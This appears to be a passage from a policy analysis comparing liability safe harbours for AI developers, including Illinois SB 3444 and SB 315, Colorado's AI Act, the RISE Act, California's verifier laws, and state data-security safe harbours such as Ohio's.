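A developer could also qualify without meeting the bill's detailed requirements. A developer with a "substantially similar" protocol would count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the basis for the EU's code of practice. It could instead sign an agreement letting a federal agency test its models. Complying with another state's similar framework law would also be enough.

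The European option has some substance, because the EU code makes developers define the risks they will accept, and the Commission can fine them. But under the Illinois bill, a developer need only have agreed to the requirements, so a court might never examine whether it had followed them. A developer would also have to let the federal agency evaluate its models, but the models would not have to pass. If SB 53 counted as a similar framework, a developer could gain immunity in Illinois by making a modest set of promises in California, even though SB 53 itself offers no such protection.

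A developer that uses the European or federal option is "deemed to have complied" with the whole subsection, including the condition about intent and recklessness, so a reckless developer might argue that it is still protected. Courts would probably reject that reading, since a state of mind is not something a company complies with, but clearer wording would have prevented the argument.

### Recklessness and candid assessments

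The recklessness condition would discourage developers from looking for dangers. Recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a serious risk, so it depends on what the company knew. Suppose Alder's testers warn that its model can help someone make a nerve agent, and Alder releases the model unchanged. After an attack, that warning could help victims prove that Alder was reckless. If Alder had never tested for such dangers, victims might be able to prove only negligence, and SB 3444 would bar their claims.

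Ramakrishnan saw a similar problem in existing law, where a company that investigates creates evidence the other side can use against it. SB 3444 would make this problem worse, because under current law a company that didn't investigate can still lose a negligence case.

Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quotes two law professors who criticised the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable regardless of fault, not only for intent or recklessness, and thought the bill set the bar "very low". Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

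### How Illinois ended up with audits instead

*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI had testified for SB 3444. The company said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Several policy experts told WIRED that the bill was more extreme than others OpenAI had supported, according to an extract in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

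By mid-May, OpenAI had distanced itself from the safe harbour, the bill's central provision. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a report that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support it. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had said nothing about the liability provision. Her account is generous to the company, since protection from liability was the bill's main legal effect.

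The Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. In mid-July, BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that as the last action. Unless lawmakers revive the bill, it will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027.

Anthropic had backed a different bill, SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have required large developers to write a plan that, if carried out successfully, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk, and banned them from using or releasing a model that posed such a risk. Alder could not have met that standard by promising only the testing it considered appropriate.

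SB 3261 would also have required yearly outside audits. Auditors would have had to identify any part of a plan that was too unclear for them to judge compliance, which directly addresses the problem of vague promises. The bill would have let the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers and $50,000 for large chatbot providers, but it would have created no new claim for injured families. It was therefore narrower than Munis suggests in describing it as making developers liable when a model seriously harms a child.

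Lawmakers moved the main ideas into SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Senate, requires a framework much like California's and a yearly audit, both starting in January 2028. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers that redact a published document must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. The auditor can read the full text.

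The Senate's version lacks SB 3261's requirement that a plan prevent unreasonable risk, so Alder can still write an undemanding framework. An auditor will check whether Alder followed it. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on what it finds. But developers still choose and pay their auditors, and the same arrangement produced false reports in audits of factories in Gujarat.

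On lawsuits, SB 315 does the opposite of SB 3444. It adds to the duties under other laws and does not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. If Birch passes its audit and its model then injures someone, the audit report will serve only as evidence.

WSGR Data Advisor describes part of SB 315 as a federal "safe harbor", which could mislead readers who have SB 3444 in mind. The provision lets a developer satisfy the Illinois act by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if that standard also covers catastrophic-risk assessment and outside audits. It spares the developer duplicate paperwork but does not stop injured people from suing.

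### Narrower protection in Colorado and Congress

Colorado's 2024 AI Act rewarded compliance more cautiously. It required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. If a developer met the act's specific duties, including giving customers documentation about the system's risks, a court had to presume that it had taken reasonable care. The attorney general could rebut that presumption with evidence to the contrary.

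Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so the presumption would have helped a developer against the state rather than in an ordinary lawsuit by an injured person. That is a smaller concession to developers than the one in SB 3444. The state has investigators and can demand documents, so it can show that a developer with good records did careless work more easily than most individuals can.

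The presumption was never tested. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado repealed and replaced the act on May 14, before its delayed start date of June 30, 2026, and set a new compliance date of January 1, 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revised law as shifting the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

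US Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would protect developers from civil lawsuits over errors their systems make when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use them to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish a model card describing the system and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and tell professionals about known failures and limits. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

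The RISE Act has two advantages over SB 3444. First, someone other than the developer can still be held liable, since a patient whose doctor relied carelessly on Birch's model could sue the doctor. Second, the documents go to a person who can use them. If Birch discloses that its model misreads scans of children, a doctor can stop using it for children, whereas a member of the public can do little with a summary of how Alder manages the risk of nerve agents. The RISE Act also lets developers redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety.

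But the protection could leave a patient with nobody to sue successfully. If the doctor used the model sensibly and it failed in a way that Birch should have discovered, the doctor would not be liable for negligence and Birch would be immune. Birch would also have less reason to look for failures it did not yet know about.

### Can private verifiers set the standard?

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, makes the strongest case against letting courts set the standard. A jury decides what a developer should have done only after someone is hurt, and its members are not experts. Fathom imagines a juror judging which tests a company should have run ten years earlier, when the field was new. It argues that developers would probably learn nothing from such a verdict about what they should do by that time.

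Fathom proposes that experts set standards of care in advance and keep updating them, and that private verifiers check whether developers meet them. It accepts that plaintiffs must still be able to take their cases to court and that courts must be able to develop the law. Those conditions fit a rebuttable presumption better than a full bar on lawsuits.

The FTC's record partly supports Fathom's worry, because companies kept making the same database mistake for two decades while the agency published complaints about it. Hand's ruling is evidence against that worry. Four years after the storm, a court with no expertise in shipping recognised that tugs needed radios, although much of the trade had not adopted them. Judges and juries are probably good enough at recognising when a cheap precaution has been neglected, but much worse at choosing between disputed testing methods.

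A verifier's standard would improve on SB 3444 because someone other than the developer would write it. Suppose a verifier requires Birch to let outside experts attack its model for eight weeks and to fix any serious problem they find. An injured user who had to rebut a presumption of care could argue that the experts had missed a well-known danger, or that Birch had changed the model since the review. A court could examine these questions about what Birch did.

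However, verifiers might compete for developers' business by being lenient. If approval also made lawsuits against developers harder to win, they would have more reason to seek out the most lenient verifier than they do with an ordinary audit. A state could reduce this risk by assigning verifiers itself and withdrawing the licences of those that approved unsafe systems.

Fathom was the source of California's SB 813, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). An early version offered developers protection in lawsuits, but the bill changed a great deal in the legislature. The January 2026 version would have created a state commission on AI standards, and that commission was still the bill's subject in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysis for a July hearing.

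Governor Newsom signed the final version on September 9. It sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits the law covers. Xinhua reports no protection from lawsuits in either law.

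OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate California system while national and international standards were still developing. The objection has some merit for companies that sell everywhere. But before a state can reward verified safety work in court, it will need competent verifiers and a record of how well their approvals predict safe behaviour.

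### Safe harbours in data security

Ohio has offered this kind of reward for data security since 2018. A company sued in tort over a breach blamed on poor security has a defence if it created, maintained and complied with a written security programme. The programme must reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as the federal government's cybersecurity standards or, for organisations it covers, the HIPAA Security Rule. How extensive the programme must be depends partly on the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data.

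Ohio's conditions are much stricter than SB 3444's, because the company can't write its own standard and has to prove that it followed the programme. Suppose a thief takes a laptop from Hazel, the three-doctor clinic, and a patient sues. A plan to encrypt the laptop would not be enough if Hazel had never carried it out. If courts checked as carefully as OCR's auditors, it might be that few healthcare organisations would qualify for protection.

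Several states have followed Ohio, but the protection they offer varies. Utah in 2021 and Iowa in 2023 adopted similar defences. Connecticut's 2021 law protects companies only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. Texas did much the same in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

Utah's law denies the defence to a company that had actual notice of a threat, failed to take known remedies within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. But a risk assessment done to improve security does not count as actual notice. This encourages candid assessments, because a company doesn't lose its protection by writing down what it finds. It could also protect a company that, like M.D. Anderson, is slow to act on its own analysis.

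None of these states appears to have shown that its law reduced breaches. The effect would be hard to isolate, partly because national companies probably run the same security programme in every state. Companies with good security also have the most to gain from the defence, so a low breach rate among companies claiming it would be weak evidence that the law reduced breaches.

Congress gave healthcare organisations a smaller reward for compliance. A law signed in January 2021 requires HHS to consider whether an organisation had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. If it did, HHS may reduce a fine, end an audit early or soften the terms of a settlement. HHS can't increase a penalty because an organisation lacked these practices. The 12-month condition prevents a hospital from getting credit for safeguards it bought after an attack. OCR explained in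 2022 that organisations had to show they were actively using the practices throughout the period, not just that they had adopted them on paper.

That is a sensible test of practice, but the reward is tiny for most organisations. A clinic like Hazel has so little to fear from OCR that even cancelling its penalty would give it almost no reason to improve its security. The 2021 law also does not affect lawsuits by patients, which cost Lehigh Valley Health Network far more than its settlement with OCR.
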